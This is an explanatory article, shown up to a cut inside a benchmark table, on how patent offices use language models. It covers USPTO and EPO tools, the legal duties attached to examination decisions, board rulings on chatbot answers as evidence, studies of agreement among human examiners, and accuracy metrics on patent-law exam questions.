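# Reliability requirements for language models that decide legal questions in patent examination

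## Patent examination and where language models are used in it

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in most countries for up to twenty years from filing. Patent offices grant that right only after examination. An examiner, usually a scientist or engineer with some training in patent law, reads the application, searches for earlier publications and decides whether the invention meets the legal requirements. Some offices have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in this work. These offices include the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and the European Patent Office (EPO), whose patents can take effect in about forty countries.

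### One application from filing to decision

In an invented example, an engineer builds a bicycle lamp that dims whenever the bicycle stops, to save the battery. On 7 March 2025 she files an application at the German patent office. It contains a description, drawings and a claim, which is the sentence that defines what she wants to protect. Her claim is for a bicycle lamp that has a light source, a battery and a motion sensor, and that dims to a comfortable brightness when the sensor detects that the bicycle has stopped. If the office grants the patent, a competitor whose lamp has all of those features infringes it, but one who leaves out the sensor probably does not.

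The first filing gives her a priority date of 7 March 2025. For the next twelve months she can file the same invention at other offices, and their examiners will still compare it with what was known before that date. The twelve months end on Saturday 7 March 2026, so the deadline moves to Monday 9 March, when she files at the USPTO and the EPO.

An examiner at each office now searches for prior art, which is what the law treats as already known at the relevant date. It consists mainly of earlier publications, but also includes certain earlier applications that were still secret at the time. Suppose the search finds four documents.

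| Document | Date | Does it count as prior art? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop catalogue showing an ordinary battery-powered bicycle lamp | Published 2015 | Yes |
| Patent for a hand torch with a motion sensor, which dims when it lies still | Published 2019 | Yes |
| Magazine article about a self-dimming bicycle lamp | Published June 2025 | No, as long as her priority date holds |
| A rival's application at the same office, for a bicycle lamp whose motion sensor works a brake light | Filed January 2025, published July 2026 | Yes: at the EPO for novelty only, at the USPTO for obviousness too |

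A claim is novel if no single item of prior art discloses everything in it. The lamp is novel because the catalogue lamp has no sensor, the torch is not a bicycle lamp, and the rival's lamp never dims. Inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness, is a harder requirement. The claim must not have been obvious from the prior art to a skilled person, a legal fiction defined as an ordinarily competent practitioner who knows everything already published in the field. An examiner might well think that this person would have put the torch's sensor into the catalogue lamp, since both are battery lights and everybody wants the battery to last. The applicant might answer that a skilled person would have avoided dimming, because a torch lying still is probably not in use, whereas a cyclist waiting at a junction still needs to be seen.

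The claim is also unclear, because a competitor cannot tell from "comfortable brightness" which lamps it covers. In the US patent statute, section 112 requires clarity, section 102 requires novelty and section 103 requires non-obviousness. Section 101 sets the rules on eligibility, which exclude abstract ideas and laws of nature and are a problem for software claims far more often than for lamp claims.

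The examiner sets out the objections in an office action (the EPO's word is "communication"), which in this case says that the claim is unclear and that it is obvious from the catalogue combined with the torch. At the USPTO the applicant normally has three months to reply and can pay to extend this to six, but she loses the application if she misses the deadline. She replaces the vague phrase with a range that her description already mentioned, 20 to 40 per cent of full power, and argues the point about junctions. The examiner then allows the claim or rejects it again, and after a rejection she can amend again, appeal or give up. Patents granted despite falling short of the legal requirements can hold back innovation or draw patent owners and users into expensive disputes, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, observed in a review of patent quality. A wrong refusal denies the inventor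 protection that the law allows her.

### Settled answers and questions of judgement

The deadline in this story has one right answer, Monday 9 March, which anyone who knows the rule can work out and anyone else can check. Which documents count as prior art is nearly as settled once the dates are clear, but the magazine article raises a harder question. It is excluded from the prior art only if the German application described the same lamp, and someone has to read that application to find out.

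On obviousness, by contrast, two careful examiners can read the same catalogue and the same torch patent and disagree without either misreading a document or getting the law wrong. Some conclusions are still demonstrably wrong, such as one that relies on the magazine article while the priority date holds. But for a middle range of cases, the best available reference answer is another person's judgement.

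If a model answers Saturday on one attempt and Monday on the next, a test can show that at least one answer is false. If it finds the lamp obvious on one attempt and inventive on the next, a test may not be able to prove either answer wrong, yet the applicant's patent could depend on which one the examiner happened to see.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates the probability of each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A run is one submission of a question to a model, with the answer it returns.

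Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. Suppose that when the model reaches the conclusion of its answer on the lamp, it gives "obvious" a probability of 60 per cent and "inventive" 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it chooses in those proportions, so two runs in five conclude "inventive". At 0.5 the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which makes the split about 69 to 31. At zero it always chooses the likelier word, which should make every run the same, though in practice answers can still vary. Lowering the temperature does not make the likelier word any more likely to be correct.

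### What the offices use

A language model can look up law for an examiner, such as how long an applicant has to reply. It can draft text that an examiner then corrects and signs. It can also decide whether the applicant gets the patent. The offices' longest-running AI tools for examiners perform searches, which is a more modest task than any of these.

Since September 2022, USPTO examiners have had Similarity Search, which takes the text of an application and returns a ranked list of similar documents. Examiners may ignore the results. Greg Vidovich, then acting deputy commissioner for patents, reported almost 850,000 uses of the office's AI-powered search system between March 2024 and February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025).

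In October 2025 the USPTO also offered automated search to applicants through the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot, or ASAP!, which sent participants a "top ten list" of possible prior art before examination began. An internal AI system produced the list using the application's classification, description, claims and abstract; the office did not say whether it was a language model. If our engineer had seen the torch patent on such a list, she could have amended her claim early, asked for a delay, or dropped the application and sought some of her fees back. The notice containing the list is not an office action and requires no reply, as IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* explains. However, Pfeiper, Pollack and Werber (2026) point out in *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* that the notice joins the application's file on publication.

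Few applicants asked to join the pilot. By 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, for 3,200 places, even though it had waived the $450 fee. IPWatchdog also reports a complaint from one attorney who took part that three of the ten documents the tool cited were barely relevant and the other seven would not have supported a rejection. Ten citations in one case are weak evidence about the tool in general. The pilot has since closed. *AI Use at the USPTO*, an overview by the law firm Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton, attributes the closure to lack of interest, though the last extension ran only to 1 June 2026 anyway. It also notes that little information about the pilot has come out since, so outsiders have to rely on anecdotes.

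**Looking up law.** Scout is a chat program that runs inside the USPTO's own systems. Jamie Holcombe, the former chief information officer, said the office had loaded its examining manual into Scout so that new examiners could ask about procedure without going to their supervisors (reported by the government technology news site MeriTalk, February 2026). Scout had perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 users at that point. By September it had more than 7,000, according to *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026).

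It is less clear what examiners may do with Scout. Slides by Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues (2025), in *USPTO Hour*, list searching the manual and "35 U.S.C. 112 considerations" among its current uses. But Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton report that only administrative staff could use the section 112 checks and the recommendations based on the manual, which is hard to reconcile with Holcombe's account of new examiners. The firm also describes a menu from which the user chooses among several versions each of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. If so, two employees who put the same question to Scout may be using different models.

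The EPO's counterpart is the Legal Interactive Platform, which uses a language model to answer questions about European patent law. The EPO's help page *Why don't I get the same answer to the same prompt* explains that such models use statistical methods rather than fixed rules and that their responses "are not entirely predictable". A user might accept this for a question about obviousness, but it is a more serious problem for the lamp's filing deadline, because only one of the possible answers preserves the priority date.

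**Drafting for an examiner.** In June 2025 the USPTO asked vendors for software that could do much of an examiner's writing. The features it wanted, listed in slides by Holcombe and colleagues, range from producing a full search report that compares the prior art with the claims to expanding an examiner's brief notes into a complete office action.

The plans that officials presented in April 2026 were more cautious. Patent examiners could not then use generative AI (systems that write text or produce other content) for official examination at all, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of a USPTO webinar. Only supervisors had an approved tool, to try it out and report back. Over the following twelve months the office meant to run small pilots on four tasks:

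- outlining what the words of a claim mean
- summarising the invention
- matching each part of a claim to a passage in the prior art
- setting out an eligibility analysis

The longer list of planned capabilities includes both settled questions and matters of judgement. One capability is tracing priority dates, where an examiner can check every step. Another is drafting the argument that a combination of documents makes a claim obvious, where a fluent draft may be persuasive even if it is wrong.

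The office promised not to expand its use of these tools without clear evidence of better quality. Snell & Wilmer report four measures: time saved on routine assembly, the clarity of first office actions, changes in how often applicants come back after a final rejection, and examiner satisfaction. A tool could do well on all four and still give wrong answers. For example, a quick, clear but mistaken rejection might persuade an applicant to give up, which would be recorded as an improvement. None of the four involves comparing the tool's answers with a reference or asking it the same question twice.

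Deborah Stephens, the chief information officer, said in the talk Will covered that an AI plug-in had summarised more than 100,000 applications for patent examiners by September 2026. The office was still looking at using AI to draft office actions. Will did not report whether the April restriction still stood. A summary is a light form of drafting, but it can still influence an examination. If a summary left out the engineer's remark about being visible at junctions, the examiner would begin without having seen her best argument.

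Then in October Barry Schindler, the Acting Commissioner for Patents, talked of giving examiners AI agents. In these programs, a language model carries out a series of steps, such as searching and opening files, without a new instruction for each. Schindler said agents "can shorten that [review process] to one year" (quoted in Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). This is a hope about future tools, and no measured results support it yet.

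The trademark side of the office has moved faster. All its examining attorneys have had Scout since 1 July 2026, and a separate tool that sorts new applications into classes had analysed 250,000 of them by then, according to USPTO's *Head of the class*. IPWatchdog attributes the warmer reception to the task, because classification has well-defined inputs and an output that staff can verify, while a prior art search takes judgement about technical context and the scope of the claim. That seems plausible, and the same difference exists between the question of the lamp's deadline and the question of whether the lamp is obvious.

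Neither office lets a model grant or refuse a patent. At the April webinar, Snell & Wilmer heard four conditions described as "not negotiable": examiners must remain the authors of record and the final decision-makers, every suggestion must be traceable to its sources, the tool must run in a secure environment, and the system must be open to explanation and audit. Traceability helps most where a source contains the answer. An examiner can use a citation to the torch patent to confirm that the torch has a motion sensor, but not that a skilled person would have moved the sensor to a bicycle.

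The closest thing to a proposal for automated decisions comes from outside the office. In *Automated Search Pilot*, Crouch (2025) recalls proposing that February a comprehensive automated examination before filing, and calls the search pilot a modest step by comparison. An April 2026 press release about MATTHEW, a supposed USPTO tool for ruling on eligibility, was a joke that made fun of eligibility law and the actor Matthew McConaughey, as Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton explain.

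### The backlog

Much of the American interest in these tools comes from workload. The USPTO's director testified that it received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before (Squires, 2026). The office has about 9,500 examiners (USPTO profile, *Barry J. Schindler*). That is about fifty new applications a year for each examiner, on top of those already waiting.

The backlog of unexamined patent applications is shrinking slowly. In April 2026 the USPTO announced that first office actions had exceeded new filings within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, puts the backlog at about 838,000 in January 2025 and 756,000 in August 2026. Squires had aimed for about 688,000 by the end of September, so the office was still some 68,000 above his target with a month left. The office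 also has an undated longer-term goal of fewer than 599,000, which would take about three years to reach at the average pace since January 2025. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. Yearly attrition rose from 2.9 per cent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 per cent in fiscal 2025 and has stayed there. Applicants now wait 11 per cent longer for a final decision than they did in January 2025.

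To reduce its backlog, the office has cut examiners' training, expanded their use of AI search and required them to review more applications. People whom GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union, warned that the heavier workload and reduced training could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination. These two changes could also weaken examiners' review of language model drafts, because examiners need time and knowledge to disagree with a draft. Without them, a model that officially only drafts comes close to making the decision. The firm Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton thinks it already sees a milder version of this problem with AI search, in the form of more obviousness rejections that combine five or more documents, perhaps because examiners rely too heavily on ranked lists. The firm calls this evidence anecdotal, and rushed examiners might produce the same pattern without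 AI.

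## What patent law requires of a decision, and how consistent human examiners are

When a language model drafts a refusal, the examiners who sign it are still responsible for all of it. Their duties come from the European Patent Convention (EPC), which the EPO applies, and in the United States from the patent statute and general administrative law. Laws on governments' use of AI add further duties. Most of the older duties existed decades before language models, but an office can turn nearly all of them into requirements it can measure before adopting a model.

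### What a decision must contain

An examiner has to apply the law that governs the application, which is not always the current law. A revised EPC took effect on 13 December 2007 and renumbered many rules. The duty to sign decisions is now in Rule 113, but the EPO's *Rule 70*, an old version still online, has almost the same wording under the earlier number. A model that cites Rule 70 for this duty makes a harmless error, because it has the substance right and only the rule number is out of date.

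Other changes to the law alter the result. The EPO's *Case Law of the Boards of Appeal* lists time limits on divisional applications (applications split off from an earlier one) that applied only between 1 April 2010 and 31 March 2014. The American definition of prior art changed for applications with an effective filing date on or after 16 March 2013. A model trained on decades of legal text has both versions of each rule in its training data and may apply either.

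Under the EPO's *Rule 111*, every decision open to appeal must also give reasons and include a notice that an appeal is possible. According to the EPO's *Reasons for the decision*, its boards of appeal have held that the reasons must allow the losing party and the board to examine whether the decision was justified. In the published headnote to T 1713/20, the board held that a decision is not reasoned if its statements leave the reader to speculate about what the examiners meant. In the headnote to T 3071/19, the board objected to evidence that exists only on a web page, because the page might change or disappear before anyone could review the decision. An applicant who has to appeal just to obtain proper reasons can get the appeal fee back, as the EPO's *Reimbursement of appeal fees* explains.

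Fluent writing can easily fail the test in T 1713/20. For example, "The skilled person would readily have adapted the known torch" gives the engineer with the bicycle lamp no reason why anyone would have moved the torch's sensor to a bicycle.

Section 132 of the US patent statute likewise requires the office to state its reasons for rejecting a claim. Under *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992), a decision of the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, the examiner must first make out a case against the claim. The burden then moves to the applicant to reply with evidence or argument. Once the applicant replies, the office decides on the whole record by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning which conclusion is more likely than not. For the lamp, a second draft that merely repeated the catalogue and the torch patent would be inadequate, because the record now includes the engineer's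 point about being visible at junctions. The share of a model's runs that reach a conclusion also doesn't measure the evidence for it. If three runs out of five end in a finding that the lamp is obvious, that does not make obviousness 60 per cent likely.

Under the European Patent Office (EPO) examination guidelines, reproduced on the reference site xepc.eu, a decision must not contain anything the parties had no chance to comment on. If a model redrafts a refusal and brings in a new document, the examiner must therefore let the applicant comment on that document before issuing the decision. According to the EPO's case law book, the decision must also show that the examiners considered the applicant's arguments, although they need not address every one.

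Someone must also take responsibility for the decision. The EPO's *Rule 113* requires decisions to carry the signature and name of the employee responsible. In J 16/17, summarised in xepc.eu's *Signatures on a decision under Rule 113 EPC*, the board called the signature an essential step by which the people who made a decision unconditionally assume responsibility for its content. That suggests the rule does not permit automatic refusals, even though it lets the office leave out the name when a computer produces a document automatically. The EPO's *Notice from the European Patent Office dated 27 March 2020* (2020) describes how parties and the public can check that every member of the examining division, normally three people, has assumed this responsibility. In the United States, a more senior examiner reviews a junior examiner's work, and examiners gain the right to sign alone only after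 several years.

Finally, the applicant can appeal. In Europe, the appeal goes to the boards of appeal. In the United States, an applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board after two rejections and then to the Federal Circuit, which can set aside findings that lack substantial evidence in the record. A reviewer therefore needs the documents and reasoning behind the decision, including any that a model supplied.

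| Duty | What an office can measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force at the right date | Share of answers that apply the correct version of the rule | Pre-2013 definition of prior art applied to the lamp's US application |
| Reasons tied to evidence | Share of cited passages that exist and support the conclusion | Torch patent cited for a bicycle mounting that it does not contain |
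| Hearing for the applicant | Share of drafts that deal with the main arguments and add no new ground | No reply to the point about junctions |
| Responsible decision-maker | Share of deliberately planted errors that examiners catch before signing | Examiner signs a draft that relies on the excluded magazine article |
| Route of appeal | Share of decisions that a second person can check from the file alone | Draft relies on a document missing from the file |
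| Equal treatment | Share of repeated runs on the same file that agree | Lamp obvious on one run and inventive on the next |

Good results on these measurements do not prove that a decision is lawful. An examiner might catch every planted error in a trial because they know they are being tested, then sign drafts without reading them during a busy month. But a poor result on any of these measurements would be a good reason not to use the model for that kind of decision.

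### Whether consistency is a legal duty

Equal treatment has the weakest basis in the written law. Neither the EPC nor the US patent statute requires two examiners to reach the same result. Much of the case law concerns a different complaint, in which an applicant or opponent points to a similar case with a different outcome and asks for that outcome.

In Europe that complaint usually fails. xepc.eu's *Following earlier decisions*, an extract from the EPO's case law book, gives three examples. In T 875/98 the board found that nothing in the convention obliged an opposition division, which hears challenges to granted patents, to follow a decision in another case, even one about closely related subject matter. The board in T 494/07 thought that deciding two apparently similar cases differently could at most be an error of judgement. In T 208/88 the board saw no serious procedural fault in departing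 from an isolated appeal decision, which it contrasted with established case law. An applicant can appeal against an error of judgement, but she has to show that the decision in her own case is wrong, and another applicant's success does not show this.

The EPC aims for uniform interpretation of its rules, so a board can refer an important point of law to the Enlarged Board of Appeal. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0162/82 (Classifying areas)* (1987) shows a limit to this. It concerned how often an examining division must invite an applicant to comment before it decides. The board held that the division has discretion, which it must exercise objectively in the light of each case, and that questions about specific cases cannot go to the Enlarged Board in isolation from their facts.

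American law is similar. In *In re Wertheim* (1976), the Federal Circuit's predecessor treated it as immaterial that the office had allowed the same or similar claims to other people. In *Application of Craig*, an appeal board came to think that an applicant's claims were patentable and that its own earlier refusal was wrong, but it refused them again because it felt bound by the earlier decision. The court reversed, holding that an office that has found claims patentable should not refuse them merely because it once refused them on grounds it no longer accepts. The case is useful for anyone choosing a model because the court put correctness ahead of consistency with an earlier decision.

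Patent law requires more of decisions within a single file. When a board of appeal sends a case back with an order to grant a patent in a specified text, that text binds the examining division, according to the headnote of T 2558/18 in Just Patent Law (2022). In T 2488/22, decided in February 2026, the board required examiners to read a claim in a "consistent and uniform manner" when testing it against the convention's different requirements (Managing IP, *EPO ruling clarifies claim interpretation beyond patentability*). An examiner therefore cannot give "motion sensor" a wide meaning to find the lamp obvious and a narrow one to find the claim clear.

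The boards disagree about whether a final decision on an application also binds the examiners of a divisional application from it. In the United States, *Application of Milton E Herr* discusses a provision of the examining manual that let examiners reject claims because the office had already ruled against the same inventor on the same or similar claims. The court compared four earlier cases in which the applicant had returned with new evidence. The rejection was upheld in two and overturned in the other two.

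These duties all apply after somebody has decided, and no rule cited here requires two first examinations of the same file to agree. The argument for such a requirement rests on the other duties. Suppose a model finds the lamp obvious on Monday and inventive on Tuesday, given the same documents and the same question. The facts, the law and the engineer's arguments have not changed, so none of them explains the different answer. An examiner who adopts Monday's draft can give reasons for refusing the claim, but the same reasons were available on Tuesday, when the model concluded the opposite. It is hard to call that an objective exercise of discretion. An American court can set aside arbitrary agency action, and it might well object to a refusal that depended on a random draw.

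This argument supports only the requirement that the choice between the two drafts not depend on chance. It does not show that just one answer was lawful, because an appeal board might uphold either draft on a close question of obviousness.

It is therefore fair to test whether a model gives the same answer when it is given the same file again, but testing whether it gives similar answers to similar files needs more care. If a tester removes the engineer's remark about junctions and the model still finds the lamp inventive, the match isn't necessarily reassuring, because the model may just as easily have ignored her best argument when it was in the file.

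### Chatbot answers as evidence

The EPO Boards of Appeal have had to consider how much weight to give a language model's answer, because parties have begun to bring such answers to hearings. The fullest reasoning is in *T 1193/23* (2025), a dispute over a patent on safely starting and stopping the rotors of a yarn-spinning machine. The claim required the operator to check the position control of the magnetic bearings, or the data link to the motor, and to block or stop the rotor if something was wrong. An earlier patent described a machine that continuously monitored the gap in a magnetic bearing and switched off the drive when the gap went outside its limits.

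The patent owner argued that "check" (*überprüfen*) means a single test and "monitor" (*überwachen*) a continuous one, and that the earlier patent therefore did not disclose the invention. At the hearing, the owner read out answers from ChatGPT that supported this reading. The owner never filed the answers in writing, and the board held that it could not take their exact content into account.

The board held that the answers would not have helped anyway, because a claim means what the skilled person would understand by it, and ChatGPT's answer is irrelevant in itself. The growing use of chatbots does not justify assuming that their answers match that understanding. The user does not know what data the model learned from, the answer can depend heavily on the context and exact wording of the question, and the claim must be read as the skilled person would have understood it at the relevant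 date. The owner could have used technical literature to prove that understanding but had filed none. The board found that the earlier patent already disclosed the claim, and the owner's five fallback versions failed too.

Other boards have reached similar conclusions. *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, an article by the patent attorney firm GJE, reports that the board in T 206/22 also rejected ChatGPT as a stand-in for the skilled person, a specialist in a defined technical field. In T 535/21, a party had asked Microsoft Copilot whether a microcontroller is more secure than a microprocessor. The board accepted that the answer might well be right but wanted independent sources to confirm it, and pointed out that Copilot displayed a warning that its statements could be wrong.

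The date is the hardest of these problems to fix. Stickland observes in *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person* that it may not be possible to make a language model disregard everything it learned after a certain day. The lamp's priority date is 7 March 2025. A model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on the magazine article of June 2025, and an instruction to ignore later publications does not remove that article's influence on the model's assessment of obviousness.

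epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach*, from the journal of the European patent attorneys' institute, makes a more basic objection. Because the skilled person is a fiction, obviousness is the result of a legal analysis. Anyone who gives the technical problem to a real program and offers its output as evidence of obviousness has replaced part of that analysis with an experiment. This is persuasive against using the output as proof. It is less persuasive against letting a model draft the analysis for an examiner to check, since examiners are also real people reasoning about a fictional one.

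In these decisions, the boards ruled on evidence that parties had offered, and none concerns an examiner's use of a model. But an examiner's refusal also needs evidence, and the objections apply equally when the office questions the model. If a model drafts a refusal that depends on the meaning of "motion sensor", the examiner should put a dictionary or textbook from before March 2025 in the file. A tester can measure how much the model's reading changes with the wording of the question, but a buyer usually cannot find out what is in the training data, which is another reason to insist on a source.

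### How far human examiners agree

There is good evidence that patent examiners disagree with one another, and a supplier whose model gives different answers on different runs can fairly point this out. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed 9,960 US applications from January 2001, handled by 2,797 examiners. By June 2008 the US patent office had granted 72 per cent of them. Within the same technology group, examiners with at least eight years' experience were 11 percentage points more likely to grant an application than those in their first two years. When they granted one, they were 13 points more likely to have done so without a rejection. They also cited about 1.7 fewer earlier patents than the newest examiners, who cited between six and seven.

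Individual examiners also differed in how many patents they cited. The technology group explained about 18 per cent of the variation in that number, after a statistical correction for the number of groups. Adding the examiner's identity raised this to 53 per cent.

Experienced examiners do not appear to receive better applications, which could otherwise explain such differences. Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors and found that most supervisors assign files within a subclass by the last digit of the serial number, which is not truly random but is unrelated to merit. They also compared the US results with decisions at the EPO. Experienced US examiners were more likely to grant applications that the EPO had rejected, but experience made no significant difference for those it had granted.

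*Patent Examiner Specialization* reports that examiners specialise in particular technologies, and to a lesser extent within subclasses, and that the more specialised ones have lower grant rates. It found no sign that certain examiners attract more important applications or broader claims. Some of the difference in grant rates between examiners may therefore come from the applications they handle, though probably not most of it.

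*Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, an older study by Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, traced 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit had decided between 1997 and 2000 to their examiners. According to Lemley and Sampat, the study found that patents from some examiners were more likely to be upheld than patents from others. Very few patents reach a court, so these 182 are a poor guide to ordinary files.

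We cannot tell from either study whether an examiner who saw the same application twice would decide it the same way. A lenient examiner and a strict one would have very different grant rates even if each was perfectly consistent, while two examiners who decided by tossing a coin would have about the same grant rate.

To hold the application constant, a researcher needs several decisions on the same invention. *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) covers 408,133 inventions that applicants tried to patent at two or more of the five largest patent offices (European, American, Japanese, Korean and Chinese) between 2000 and 2006. For 31.3 per cent of the inventions, at least one office granted a patent and at least one refused. The refusals include some European applications that applicants withdrew after a negative search report.

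Offices may disagree because some are stricter than others, or because one of them has misapplied its own standard. The researchers separated the two with a statistical model in which an office grants a patent when

merit − standard − adjustments + chance > 0.

An invention's merit is the same at every office. Each office has its own standard, and the adjustments cover factors such as the number of claims and whether the applicant is local. Chance covers everything particular to the examiner, including what the researchers call the examiner's "mood". They assumed that chance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one and is independent across decisions.

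On this basis, the offices reached different results on 20.8 per cent of inventions because their standards differed, and on another 10.5 per cent because an office made a mistake. Japan had the strictest standard and China the most lenient. At the EPO, 91.7 per cent of decisions fitted the office's own standard, 4.7 per cent were mistaken grants and 3.5 per cent were mistaken refusals. At the USPTO, 93.8 per cent of decisions fitted the office's own standard, and most of the mistakes were refusals.

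The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often two examiners at one office would disagree about an application. If the application is exactly on the line between grant and refusal, each examiner has a 50 per cent chance of granting it, so they disagree half the time. If it is one unit above the line, roughly the gap between the estimated American and European standards, each grants it 84 per cent of the time and they disagree in about 27 per cent of cases (2 × 0.84 × 0.16). At two units above, disagreement falls to about 4 per cent. It is plausible that disagreement is concentrated in close cases, but these percentages follow from the formula's assumptions, because nobody in the study examined an application a second time.

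For the same reason, the 10.5 per cent is not the rate at which examiners contradict themselves. The five offices conduct their own searches, and applicants can amend their claims differently at each, so two examiners may not have judged exactly the same claim against the same documents. The method can identify a mistake only where offices disagree. If all five overlooked the same catalogue and granted the patent, the model would count five correct decisions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe work by Frakes and Wasserman that similarly used European and Japanese outcomes to study whether the time allowed for a US examination affects the patent's validity. That design also compares one office's decisions with another's.

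The USPTO came closer to a repeat test in 2000, when it began a "second-pair-of-eyes" programme that re-examined business-method applications. It has since ended the programme, and the data are not public. De Rassenfosse and colleagues quote a criticism that the reviews were subjective and followed no apparent standard. Even a well-run programme would have measured only agreement between two people. To measure one examiner's consistency, an office would have to give that examiner the same file again after enough time to forget it, and none of these studies did that.

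### Human performance as a minimum for a model

It would make little sense to reject a model for occasional disagreement on close questions of obviousness if careful examiners disagree just as often. The applicant would lose a better or faster examination and gain nothing in consistency. But showing that examiners disagree as often requires a human disagreement rate for the same task, and the published figures measure something else. If a supplier compared a model's 5 per cent disagreement between runs with the 31.3 per cent of inventions that had split results, it would be comparing one model on one question with up to five offices applying different standards.

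The argument is also much weaker for questions with a settled answer, such as the lamp's filing deadline. The office can use human error rates on such questions to judge how much checking it needs, but those errors don't make a wrong deadline acceptable.

A larger difficulty is that one model may handle files that would otherwise go to hundreds of people. Suppose 1,000 applications all depend on the rule that moves a deadline from Saturday to Monday, and the office divides them equally among 100 examiners. Each examiner independently has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding the rule and getting all ten of their applications wrong. On average, 50 applications are decided wrongly, and there is about a 98 per cent chance that the number is between 10 and 100. If the office instead gives all 1,000 to one model, which also has a 5 per cent chance of having the rule wrong and applies it the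 same way every time, the average is still 50. But there is a 95 per cent chance that no applications are decided wrongly and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are.

The second kind of failure is also harder to notice. When five examiners in a hundred misread a rule, attorneys who deal with several examiners will see their clients treated differently and complain. A model that misreads the rule treats every client the same way, so attorneys have no difference to notice. Asking the model again does not help, because this is a stable error, a wrong answer that the model gives on every run. An examiner reviewing the drafts might catch it, but each of the hundred reviewers would see a confidently worded draft that agreed with all the others.

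Human examiners also make correlated errors, so the contrast is less stark in practice. They share a manual, training courses and supervisors, and the experienced examiners in Lemley and Sampat's data are more generous to applicants, which looks like a tendency that many of them share. An error that a model repeats across files is also easier to correct once found. The office can correct the model in one place and, if it has kept proper records, look up every file the error affected. It can also look up decisions by examiner, but when several examiners have misread a rule, it must find out which ones and correct each of them.

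Human consistency is a reasonable minimum for a model's stability on questions of judgement, provided the office sets a separate and stricter limit on errors that could repeat across many files. The office would first have to measure how consistent its examiners are. It could take closed applications, remove the outcome, give each to two examiners, and return it to one of them several months later. Lemley and Sampat put the average examination at eighteen hours, so examining 100 applications three times each would take 5,400 hours, or about three years of one examiner's time. Asking only whether one claim is obvious over documents already in the file would take far less time, and the office could put the same question to the model.

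## Testing whether answers and reasons are correct

To find out how often a model is right, a patent office needs questions whose answers it already knows. For obviousness, the reference answer is usually what an examiner or an appeal board decided, so some of the model's apparent errors will be mistakes in the reference answer.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference answers. If 800 of the 1,000 claims in a test deserve rejection, a model that rejects every claim without reading it scores 80 per cent.

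Precision and recall describe how well a model handles one class of answer, which testers call the positive class. If that class is "reject", then:

- precision = correct rejections ÷ all the rejections the model made
- recall = correct rejections ÷ all the claims that deserved rejection
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When "reject" is the positive class, the model that always rejects has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.89. If the tester makes "allow" the positive class instead, the same model's F1 score is 0, because it never allows anything. A buyer therefore learns very little from an F1 score unless the supplier names the positive class. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so the tester doesn't have to choose a positive class. For this model it is 0.44.

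Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 claims right. Model A wrongly allows 100 claims, and model B wrongly rejects 100.

| | Always rejects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 with "reject" as positive | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| F1 with "allow" as positive | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Undeserving claims it allows | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Deserving claims it rejects | 100% | 0% | 50% |

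One in three of the claims that model A allows should have been rejected. These errors harm competitors and their customers, who took no part in the examination and have to challenge the patent after grant or work around it. Model B rejects half of the applicants who deserve a patent. Those applicants at least know about the rejection and can reply or appeal, though some will give up. An office therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error.

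Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. On a test with 500 claims of each kind, the same two models would score about 94 and 75 per cent with unchanged error rates. A supplier can make model B look as good as model A, or far worse, by choosing the test set.

### The European patent attorneys' examination

People who want to represent clients before the EPO normally have to pass the European Qualifying Examination. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, tested thirteen model set-ups on legal questions from its pre-examination. They used the twelve papers set between 2012 and 2024 (the EPO cancelled the 2020 paper). Each paper has ten legal questions, each with four statements to mark true or false. Of the 480 statements, 46 per cent were true. The researchers also asked the models to justify their answers.

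OpenAI's o1 came first, with an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.81 when "true" is the positive class. One passage of the study gives the F1 score as 0.84, but o1's precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.82 yield 0.81. The table compares some of the other results with two strategies that require no legal knowledge.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
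| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, on the researchers' server | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's cloud service | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Always "true" | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
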